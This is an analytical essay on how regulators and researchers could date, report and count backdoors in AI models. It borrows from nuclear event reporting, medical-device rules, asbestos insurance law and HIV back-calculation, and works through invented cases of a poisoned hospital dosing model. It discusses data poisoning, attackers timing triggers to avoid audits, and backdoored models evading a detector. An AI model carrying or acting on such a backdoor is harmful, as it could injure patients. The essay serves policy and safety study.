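Nuclear plants have standby equipment, such as emergency generators, that may go unused for years. Much like a backdoor, a fault in this equipment can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. *Licensee event report system*, a US regulation published online in the eCFR, gives a plant's operator 60 days from discovery to report certain events and conditions in writing, including any condition that "could have prevented" safety systems from shutting down the reactor, removing heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. The reports go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which uses them to spot trends and early signs of serious trouble, and to inform other plants.

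One example in the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2013) is close to version A. A panel that helps control an emergency generator has lacked proper earthquake supports since the plant was built. The generator could pass every ordinary test and still fail in an earthquake. The operator must report the fault even if no earthquake has struck. By the same reasoning, version A would be reportable if patients' safety depended on the model, because the backdoor could have stopped it from working properly when it was needed.

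When a test reveals a fault, the operator often can't tell how long it has been there. The NRC therefore uses default dates for when the fault began, unless firm evidence such as maintenance records shows otherwise. The table applies these defaults to version A, treating the scan of 4 October as the test.

| Test and evidence | Date of the fault | In version A |
|---|---|---|
| Test on time, no firm evidence of an earlier start | Day of the test | 4 October |
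| Test on time, firm evidence of an earlier start | Day the evidence supports | 1 May |
| Test late, no firm evidence of another date | Day the test was due | 1 July, if a scan was due then |

In the NRC's worked example, a monthly test finds that a standby component does not work. The plant may run without it for seven days, and then has eight hours to shut down. Records show that workers assembled the component wrongly 30 days earlier, and that the check after their work could not have revealed the mistake. The fault therefore lasted 30 days, and the operator has to report it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the maintenance records would be the poisoned pages in its stored training data and saved copies of the model that already respond to the trigger.

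The default for timely tests, which treats a fault as beginning on the day of the test, is meant only to spare operators from reporting every routine failure. If a fault began that day and operators repaired it promptly, it has not exceeded the permitted time. The default is not an estimate of when faults usually begin. If an AI incident database copied it, many backdoors would carry the date of a scan, and readers might mistake a month of heavy scanning for a wave of attacks.

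The NRC's default for late tests would be more useful for AI. A developer that had to scan its model by 1 July but waited until October would have to explain a fault dated to July, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Reporting clocks that start only when the developer actually knows of a fault can reward delay. However, the NRC's approach depends on a fixed test schedule, and the AI laws discussed earlier do not set one for backdoor scans.

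The 60 days begin when somebody first sees the problem, even if an engineer reviews it later. On a strict reading, they would start with the flag on 4 October, and the report would be due by 3 December. The NRC accepts that some hidden conditions need an evaluation first, but the speed of the evaluation should match the danger, and the operator should report once there is significant doubt about whether the equipment works. A flag that comes with a working trigger would surely raise such doubt. A bare score from an unreliable tool might not, and the 60 days could then run from the confirmation on 25 October to 24 December.

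Operators can withdraw reports that turn out to be unfounded. The NRC deletes cancelled written reports from its database, but it keeps withdrawn telephone notifications together with the withdrawal. Keeping withdrawn reports is the better practice for backdoor scans, because a record of false alarms helps others judge how much to trust a tool.

The telephone notifications are for events that the NRC needs to know about within hours. Some commenters objected to making urgent calls about events that were already over, but the NRC kept the requirement for most events from the three years before discovery. Version A would still be in progress on 25 October, because every running copy of the model contains the backdoor. These rules may change before then, because the NRC proposed in September 2026 to update its requirements for reporting defects and non-emergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear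 Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Medical devices: a malfunction that has hurt nobody

US manufacturers of medical devices have 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* also requires them to report a malfunction, even one that harmed nobody, if a repeat in the same or a similar device would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

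This wording suits a backdoor because it concerns how dangerous a repeat would be rather than how likely it is. In version A, nobody knows how often the trigger will appear in hospitals, but engineers who have watched the model recommend a lethal dose know what could happen if it did.

It is less clear that the model has malfunctioned, since it has given every hospital the correct answers. The first wrong dose appears in the engineers' test on 25 October, which would probably be enough to count as a malfunction. The information that prompts a report can come from any source, and the parallel rule for importers in the eCFR explicitly includes a firm's own research, testing and evaluation. If the model were a medical device, the report would be due on 24 November. The manufacturer might object that its engineers provoked the failure with an input no doctor would type, but that would be a weak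 defence because somebody planted the behaviour in order to use it. The test result can therefore count as a malfunction for reporting, even though it does not count as an activation when measuring how long the backdoor was dormant.

A separate rule in eCFR shortens the deadline to five working days if the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A confirmed backdoor in a model that hospitals are still using to calculate doses could well qualify. If the manufacturer recognised this at once, the report would be due on Monday, 1 November.

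Both deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, because they are meant to get a dangerous device fixed or withdrawn before it injures anyone. The date the fault arose does not affect the deadlines, though the manufacturer would need it to work out which versions to recall. Under *21 CFR Part 803*, which contains the full device-reporting rules, the 30 days can start when any employee learns of the problem, so managers cannot gain time by staying uninformed.

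The device rules also make it harder to report a fault without looking for victims. According to the FDA's *Summary of MDR Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer's report must include whatever is reasonably known to it, which covers information it already has and information it could get by contacting the hospital. A developer under this duty would almost certainly have to check its own logs. In version B, it would have had to look for the injury of 15 August when reporting the malfunction, whereas California's law lets the developer wait until it has discovered an injury.

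A duty this broad produces many reports. Most of the device reports the FDA receives each year are about malfunctions, so the total is a poor measure of how many patients devices have harmed.

### Asbestos insurance: four dates for one disease

Nuclear and device reports exist mainly to help people learn from a fault and act on it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both this purpose and accountability, because the fear of penalties discourages reports. In insurance law, by contrast, the date assigned to an injury that develops over many years determines which insurer has to pay.

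The main asbestos case is *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Keene made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972 and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits, typically from people who had installed it or their survivors. Four companies insured Keene at different times between 1961 and 1980. Their policies covered liability for "bodily injury" during the policy period, but workers often fell ill long after inhaling the fibres. Each insurer either denied responsibility or accepted only part of it.

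Courts have given four answers to the question of when such an injury occurs. Under the exposure theory, it occurs when the worker inhales the fibres. Another appeals court adopted this theory in *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980). Under the manifestation theory, it occurs when the disease becomes apparent. The First Circuit chose this theory in *Eagle-Picher Industries Inc v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982) and defined manifestation as the point when doctors could reasonably have diagnosed the disease. Under the injury-in-fact theory, it occurs when the body suffers real harm, even if experts can establish this only afterwards. This theory comes from *American Home Products*, a case under New York law, and the D.C. Circuit used that case as its starting point for more than 200 asbestos claims in *Abex Corporation v. Maryland Casualty Company*. Under the continuous trigger theory,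 the injury occurs throughout the period from first exposure to manifestation.

Suppose a worker inhaled Keene's asbestos from 1964 to 1966. Medical evidence later shows that real damage began in 1970 and kept getting worse, and doctors could first diagnose the disease in 1978.

| Theory | Years in which the injury occurs | Keene's insurers in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1964 to 1966 | Insurance Company of North America (INA) |
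| Injury in fact | 1970 to 1978 | Aetna, Hartford and Liberty |
| Manifestation | 1978 | Liberty |
| Continuous trigger | 1964 to 1978 | INA, Aetna, Hartford and Liberty |

In *Keene*, the D.C. Circuit held that inhaling asbestos, the development of the disease in the body and its manifestation each trigger the insurance policies in force at the time. The court thought Keene had bought certainty. If only exposure counted, Keene would have had no cover for a worker who inhaled asbestos before Keene was insured and fell ill afterwards. Insurers could also have exploited a rule that counted only manifestation, by ceasing to sell adequate cover once the danger was widely known, around 1976, and leaving Keene to pay for thousands of diseases that were already developing. Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene*, an insurance newsletter article, describes the ruling as the birth of the "continuous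 or triple trigger".

One loss can fall in many years under this rule because the court treated the disease as a single process, covered by every policy in force during any part of it. The worker's disease in the table falls in 15 calendar years but is still one loss. Keene can choose which insurer pays, and the insurers then divide the cost among themselves. The court also refused to let Keene add up the limits of its policies. If the damages came to $300,000 and each policy paid at most $100,000 per injury, Keene would receive $100,000, however many policies covered the disease.

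Judge Wald, who agreed with only part of the decision, thought Keene should pay a share for the years in which it had no insurance. Layton prefers this solution in *Manifestation*, a law review note critical of *Eagle-Picher*. Layton also points out that the facts and issues in *Forty-Eight Insulations*, *Keene* and *Eagle-Picher* were essentially the same. The three courts chose different dates because they interpreted the insurance policies differently, much as three database editors could date the same backdoor differently.

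Version A would not trigger a liability policy of this kind under any of the four theories, because nobody has suffered a bodily injury. In version B, the trigger date would probably be 15 August under all four, because the patient encounters the backdoor's effect and is injured that day. The poisoned training is at most the "occurrence" that led to the injury. The D.C. Circuit held that the injury, not the occurrence, must fall within the policy period, so a policy that expired on 30 June would not pay even though the backdoor was already in the model.

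The theories would matter in version A if the developer had insured the model itself against damage under a policy with similar wording. The damage would date from 1 May under the exposure theory and from October under the manifestation theory. If a new insurer had taken over on 1 July, a continuous trigger could involve both insurers. But the case for including the months between May and October is weaker than for asbestos, because asbestos damage progresses as lung tissue goes on reacting to the fibres, while a model's weights stay the same after training.

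A continuous trigger is also less justified in statistics. The D.C. Circuit reasoned from the policies' purpose of protecting the policyholder, and courts generally interpret unclear insurance contracts in the policyholder's favour. That is a good reason to choose a wide range of dates when someone has paid for protection, but it does not help a researcher decide which year a backdoor belongs to.

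### Limitation law: knowledge and an outer limit

Keene's insurers also relied on cases about time limits for lawsuits, in which an injury began only when the disease became apparent. The D.C. Circuit gave these cases little weight because "injury" has a different function in limitation law, where its date decides whether a person can still sue.

Under the discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts when the injured person knows, or should have known, of the injury. The US Supreme Court's *Urie v. Thompson* (1949) shows why. Urie had breathed silica dust on steam locomotives for about 30 years before lung disease forced him to stop working. The law gave him three years to sue. If those years had been counted from when he inhaled the dust, he could have lost much or all of his claim before knowing he was ill, so the Court counted from when the disease became apparent.

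No patient has a claim in version A. The hospital might still sue the developer for the cost of replacing the model, and the time limit for suing would usually start when the hospital learned of the backdoor. If the developer warned it on 25 October 2027 and the local limit was three years, the hospital would have until 25 October 2030. The time limit for the developer's own claim against the attacker, if anyone could identify the attacker, might start slightly earlier, because a court could decide that a careful developer would have confirmed the flag of 4 October in less than three weeks.

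With only a discovery rule, a manufacturer could face new lawsuits indefinitely. A statute of repose prevents this by setting a deadline that runs from the manufacturer's act, usually the sale of the product, regardless of what anyone knows about the fault. The deadline can pass before the injury happens, which bars the claim. This is hard on people whose injuries appear late, but manufacturers know when their liability ends, and courts don't have to try cases after the evidence has disappeared.

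The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which also covers software, sets two time limits on claims. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

In version A, the ten years would run from the release on 1 June 2027, not the insertion on 1 May, and end in June 2037. Release is a practical starting point because it leaves a public record, whereas the developer may never establish exactly when the backdoor formed. If the trigger first appeared in 2038 and injured a patient at once, a claim against the developer would normally be too late. The 25-year limit would probably not help the patient, because only the defect, not the injury, had stayed hidden for years. However, a substantial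 modification starts a new ten-year period, so a major update in 2030 that still contained the backdoor could allow claims until 2040.

Under the nuclear rule, operators generally have to report an event only if it occurred within the three years before its discovery. A backdoor in a model still in use would meet that condition regardless of its age, because the fault is ongoing. If the developer had retired the model four years before finding the backdoor, a rule like this would not require a report.

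### Where the comparison fails

These rules mostly deal with causes that have no intentions. The timing of an earthquake does not depend on whether a generator's supports are weak, and the timing of harm from asbestos does not depend on when an insurance policy expires. Past experience is therefore a reasonable guide to future harm, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that insurers can learn of developing losses from statistics. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait for a valuable target or for the month after an audit, so years without an activation are a poor guide to future activations. A trigger that users type by chance is more like an earthquake.

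Tests are also less reliable for deliberate faults than for accidental ones, such as a badly assembled pump, because an attacker who knows the test can prepare for it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade a detection method, the method missed all of them. A default date based on the last test is sound only if that test would have found the fault, which is often not the case for a backdoor.

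Publishing a report on a backdoor might also prompt the attacker to use it while copies of the model are still running, whereas news of a weak control panel does not make an earthquake more likely. If the report reveals the trigger, other people can use it too. People tried the ScreenOS password on a decoy the day it was published. The NRC already tells operators to leave security information out of the summaries in its database. Reports on backdoors would need similar protection, at least until the developer has withdrawn the model.

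The other main difference is that every copy of a model has the same fault. Keene's workers inhaled different amounts of asbestos in different years, so each claim needed its own evidence. One investigation of a model can establish the insertion date for every copy, and if engineers confirm a backdoor in one copy, all the others have it too.

But identical copies also make some familiar evidence useless for dating a fault. In one of the NRC's examples, several safety valves fail a test in the same way, which suggests that the problem developed gradually and began before the test. Finding the same backdoor at 300 hospitals would not show how old it is, because copying alone explains the pattern.

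Exact copies of a model also cannot back each other up. Under one of the NRC's criteria, operators do not have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working. A hospital that checked the model's doses with a second copy would not have a working backup, because the same trigger could make both copies recommend the same wrong dose. This is closer to a single cause disabling two supposedly independent safety systems, which nuclear operators must report.

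## Counting models: how each dating rule changes the statistics

Even when the number of attacks is constant, the choice of dating rule alone can make it appear to rise or fall. So few cases of backdoored models are known that showing how this happens requires invented numbers.

### A constant rate that seems to rise or fall

Suppose attackers insert twelve backdoors at the start of each year, and auditors have a 50% chance each year of finding each one that is still hidden. On average, the auditors find six of the first twelve in the first year, three in the second and 1.5 in the third.

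| Inserted at the start of | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 | Found in year 3 | Known after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Year 2 | | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Year 3 | | | 6 | 6 |
| All backdoors | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 25.5 |

The known cases fall from 10.5 to 6 when charted by year of insertion (last column) and rise from 6 to 10.5 when charted by year of discovery (bottom row). The attackers behaved the same way every year, and 10.5 of their 36 backdoors are still hidden.

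The insertion chart falls because auditors have had three years to find cases in the oldest group and only one to find those in the newest. Waiting won't remove the fall, because a year later the third group will have 9 known cases but a new fourth group will have only 6. The rise in the discovery chart does slow over time, with 11.25 cases in the fourth year and 11.6 in the fifth. Discovery dates are therefore most misleading in the early years of auditing, and AI developers are in those years now.

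Comparing the groups over the same period after insertion corrects the insertion chart. Auditors found six backdoors from each group within a year of insertion, so there is no trend. The comparison needs an insertion date and a discovery date for every case, but the AI Incident Database and MITRE's catalogue each record only one event date.

A chart of backdoors by discovery date can also hide a fall in attacks. If attackers inserted twelve backdoors in the first year, six in the second and three in the third, and auditors found half of all undiscovered backdoors each year, they would find 6, 6 and 4.5. Discoveries would fall by only a quarter while insertions fell by three-quarters. Counts of HIV diagnoses have the same weakness. *Tracking elimination of HIV transmission in men who have sex with men*, a study of England, points out that the diagnoses in any period include both old and recent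 infections, so they do not equal the new infections in that period.

### Activation and discovery as competing events

A hidden backdoor may also activate before anyone finds it. Statisticians would treat activation and discovery as competing events and ask which comes first. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019) model HIV this way in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, where an infected person's disease may progress before or after a test reveals the infection.

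Let a be the yearly rate at which hidden backdoors activate and d the yearly rate at which auditors discover them. In any short period, the chance of activation is proportional to a and the chance of discovery to d. If both rates stay constant, the share of backdoors that activate first is:

a / (a + d)

With a at 0.1 and d at 0.4, 20% activate before discovery. If more auditing raises d to 0.9, the share falls to 10%. (For a backdoor that does not activate, a discovery rate of 0.4 means a 33% chance of discovery within a year, and a rate of 0.9 means 59%.)

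More auditing can therefore reduce harm while raising the number of discoveries. The next table assumes that attackers insert twelve backdoors a year at an even rate, and that the numbers had settled before auditing increased. It counts each backdoor once, by whichever event came first.

| Yearly number | Before the increase | First year after | Second year after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
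| Discovered before activation | 9.6 | 17.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| Activated before discovery | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Discoveries nearly double at first because 24 hidden backdoors had accumulated and auditors are now finding them faster. A minister who saw only the upper row would think that attacks had surged, although the number of backdoors that activate undetected is falling toward half its old level. A chart that dates incidents by activation would show the improvement but leave out every case like version A.

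Researchers could chart the harmful and harmless cases separately if databases marked them consistently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a classification that distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. At the time, only 214 of the database's incidents had been classified this way.

Brizzi and colleagues assume that progression to AIDS always results in a diagnosis. A backdoor's activation is less likely to lead to its discovery. In version B, engineers confirmed the backdoor 71 days after it had injured a patient, for reasons unrelated to the injury. If auditors eventually find every backdoor, including those that have already activated, discoveries will settle at twelve a year at any level of auditing, so the initial surge will still occur but the long-run rise will not.

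The calculation also assumes that auditing does not affect the attacker. An attacker who hears that scanners are improving might use a backdoor sooner. If that raised a from 0.1 to 0.225, 20% of backdoors would again activate before discovery, despite the extra auditing. It would not change how often users type a trigger by chance.

Publishing the number of audits next to the number of discoveries would help, but a fall in discoveries could still have more than one explanation. *Fall in new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men* reports on five London clinics where quarterly HIV tests rose from 8,820 in early 2013 to 14,820 in the summer of 2016. New diagnoses fell by 32% between the last two years of that period. Fewer people may have been catching HIV, or earlier testing may already have found many of the old infections. In the second case, the fall would resemble the drop from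 17.6 to 13.3 in the table, where the number of insertions never changes.

The clinics' extra tests also went mostly to people who had been tested within the previous two years. The number of other people tested stayed at about 5,000 a quarter. Similarly, scanning the same hundred AI models twice as often would find fewer backdoors than scanning two hundred different ones, so a useful audit count would include the number of separate models as well as the number of scans.

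### Working back from discoveries to insertions

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating past infections from later diagnoses. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, explain why HIV needs one: without treatment, the stage with no symptoms typically lasts 8 to 11 years, so new AIDS cases show what the epidemic was like long before. The method, back-calculation, uses the usual delay between infection and diagnosis to work out when the infections must have happened. With insertion in place of infection and discovery in place of diagnosis, the formula is:

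N(t) = Σ I(s) × f(t − s), for s = 1 to t

N(t) is the expected number of discoveries in year t, I(s) is the number of backdoors inserted in year s, and f(t − s) is the probability that auditors find a backdoor t − s years after its insertion. An analyst calculates N(t) by multiplying the insertions in each past year s by f(t − s) and adding the results. If the discoveries and the delay probabilities are known, the analyst can solve for the insertions.

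In the opening example, the chance of discovery is 0.5 in the year of insertion, 0.25 in the next year and 0.125 in the year after that. The six discoveries in year 1 therefore imply 6 / 0.5 = 12 insertions. In year 2, 12 × 0.25 = 3 of the nine discoveries come from the year 1 insertions, and the other six imply 12 new insertions. The same back-calculation gives 12 insertions for year 3, so the insertion rate was constant even though the number of discoveries rose each year.

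In *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men*, Birrell, Gill and colleagues (2013) used a more elaborate version to separate changes in testing from changes in infection in England and Wales. Between 2001 and 2010, testing expanded 3.7-fold and the estimated average time to diagnosis fell from four years. A count of diagnoses alone could not have shown how much of any change came from testing.

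This is hard to apply to backdoors mainly because nobody knows the delays. Sun and colleagues report the same criticism of the HIV method, whose results depend strongly on the assumed delay. The table shows what an analyst would conclude from 6, 9 and 10.5 discoveries under three assumptions.

| Assumed chance of discovery in any year | Insertions in year 1 | Insertions in year 2 | Insertions in year 3 |
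|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 18 | 15 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 75% | 8 | 10 | 11 |

An analyst who underestimates the auditors will conclude that attacks are falling, and one who overestimates them will conclude that attacks are rising. Because the discoveries are the same in each row, they cannot be used to tell which assumption is right.

Measuring the delays in known cases would underestimate the average delay, because the slowest discoveries have yet to happen. Counted in whole years, the average delay among the 25.5 known backdoors in the opening example is 0.35 years, but the true average is one year. HIV researchers take the delay from separate studies that follow infected people over time. The closest equivalent for AI would be to plant harmless backdoors in test models and record how long independent auditors take to find them, although a real attacker might hide a backdoor better.

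The delays can also change. Sun and colleagues describe how HIV treatment lengthened the time from infection to AIDS in the 1990s, which made older estimates of that delay unsuitable. A better scanner would shorten the delay before backdoors are discovered, while attackers who learned to evade it would lengthen the delay again. The formula can use a different set of probabilities for each insertion year, but someone would have to estimate each set.

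Small numbers also make back-calculation unreliable. Suppose chance produced 4, 11 and 9 discoveries instead of the expected 6, 9 and 10.5. Even with the correct delays, back-calculation would give 8, 18 and 7 insertions, a sharp peak that never happened. An error in one year's estimate pushes the next year's in the opposite direction. Epidemiologists deal with this by assuming that infections change smoothly over time. This is reasonable for a virus, but less so for a few attackers who may all act in the same month.

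Back-calculation can at best estimate how many detectable backdoors attackers have inserted, because some backdoors will never be found. Untreated HIV usually causes illness eventually, but a dormant backdoor may never do anything. If half of all backdoors were undetectable, 24 insertions a year would produce the same discoveries as 12 a year that were all detectable, and no amount of discovery data would let analysts distinguish the two cases.

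Even for HIV, which has far better data, the methods give different results. According to *HIV Trends in the United States*, diagnoses among males fell by 2.8% a year from 2008 to 2013. One model estimated that new infections fell by 3.5% a year, another estimated 1.5%, and a third estimated that they were stable. Each model used more than 30,000 diagnoses a year.

A rougher calculation shows how much the unknown delay matters. *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected* states that, when conditions stay constant, the number of undiagnosed people equals the new infections per year multiplied by the average time to diagnosis. If auditors steadily found twelve backdoors a year, about 6 would be hidden at any time with an average delay of 177 days, as in the invented case, and 40 with an average delay of 40 months, as with the older ScreenOS backdoor.

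### One dataset, 42 models, three activations

The statistics also depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose an attacker poisons one dataset and two developers each train a base model on it. Other firms adapt these into forty derived models, all of which keep the backdoor. The trigger then activates the backdoor at three hospitals.

| What counts as one incident | Number | What the number is useful for |
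|---|---|---|
| A poisoned dataset | 1 | Counting successful attacks |
| A base model trained on it | 2 | Finding the training runs that let the poison in |
| Any model with the backdoor | 42 | Planning withdrawals and repairs |
| An activation | 3 | Measuring how often the backdoor acted |

The count of 42 would be hard to establish, because training on clean data may have weakened the backdoor in some derived models and somebody would have to test every derived model. The other three counts also require evidence, but they involve fewer checks.

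Changing the unit counted can reverse a trend, just as changing the dating rule can. If ten poisoned datasets each compromised one model in the first year, and one poisoned dataset compromised 42 models in the second, an accurate count of attacks would fall from 10 to 1, while an accurate count of compromised models would rise from 10 to 42. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm across many deployments of one model among the field's open problems.

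Counts from existing databases can differ widely. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among users in the United States. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles that combined many cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, but some described so many conversations that the estimated total was between 10,014 and 110,025.

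Any of these totals can also grow simply because people use AI more. In the same study, the estimated number of harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%. The equivalent rates for backdoors would be compromised models per model released, or activations per use of a compromised model. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks, like failed attempts at poisoning, go unreported.

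### Variants and joint reports

The AI Incident Database can record repeated events as "variants" of a known incident instead of treating each as wholly new. McGregor and colleagues proposed this in 2022 because editors could not investigate every event from systems that might fail thousands of times. A variant is a separate incident that involves the same AI system as the known one, with similar causes and harms. The original definition required the same causes, but Atherton and McGregor now accept "substantially similar" ones.

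Under the numbering scheme that McGregor and colleagues proposed, the first hospital's injury might be AIID:5000, and the other two AIID:5000.1 and AIID:5000.2. A researcher could count only the main numbers and get one incident, or count every entry and get three. The prefix AIID identifies the database that issued the number, so that other countries' databases could refer to the same event.

The three injuries qualify as variants only if the hospitals used the same system. If one hospital's model came from the other developer, editors would probably open a second incident and link the two as related. Atherton and McGregor advise the same when the system is unknown. They also let editors keep one record for a whole campaign and separate records for events within it, so the three injuries could produce four records, and adding them up would count the same harm twice. Models whose backdoor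 had never activated would not add to the count of incidents.

The EU's *Code of Practice*, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, lets developers report similar incidents together, but the incidents remain separate. If a joint report covered three injuries, a regulator counting reports would record one, while a regulator counting injuries would record three. The Code does not define "similar" and leaves the decision to combine reports to the developer, who may prefer to file fewer.

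Variants have no time limit, whereas joint reports cover only incidents that occur "within the reporting timelines". Suppose that in version B the log search of 8 November had revealed two more injuries, on 3 September and 20 October. Read literally, the Code would not allow a joint report, because all three injuries happened before the reporting clock started. It would make more sense to go by when the developer learned of the injuries, which was the same day for all three. The Code's wording does not settle whether the developer would have to file three reports or one.

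The Code and the AI Incident Database may also count derived models differently. The Code's glossary says that versions fine-tuned for different purposes can be versions of the same model, so one developer could probably report injuries from two such versions together. An editor of the database might regard the two versions as different systems. Under the Code, two developers would each have to report on their own models, even if the same dataset had poisoned both.

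| Three similar injuries from one poisoned dataset | AI Incident Database | *Code of Practice* |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, within days of each other | 1 incident with 2 variants | 1 report, if the developer combines them |
| Same model, months apart | 1 incident with 2 variants | Up to 3 reports |
| Models from two developers | At least 2 related incidents | At least 2 reports |

The numbers in the last row reflect how many companies trained on the data, although there was only one attack. If every record named the poisoned dataset, the base model and the derived model, researchers could group the records by attack, by model or by injury, which they could not do from a published total.
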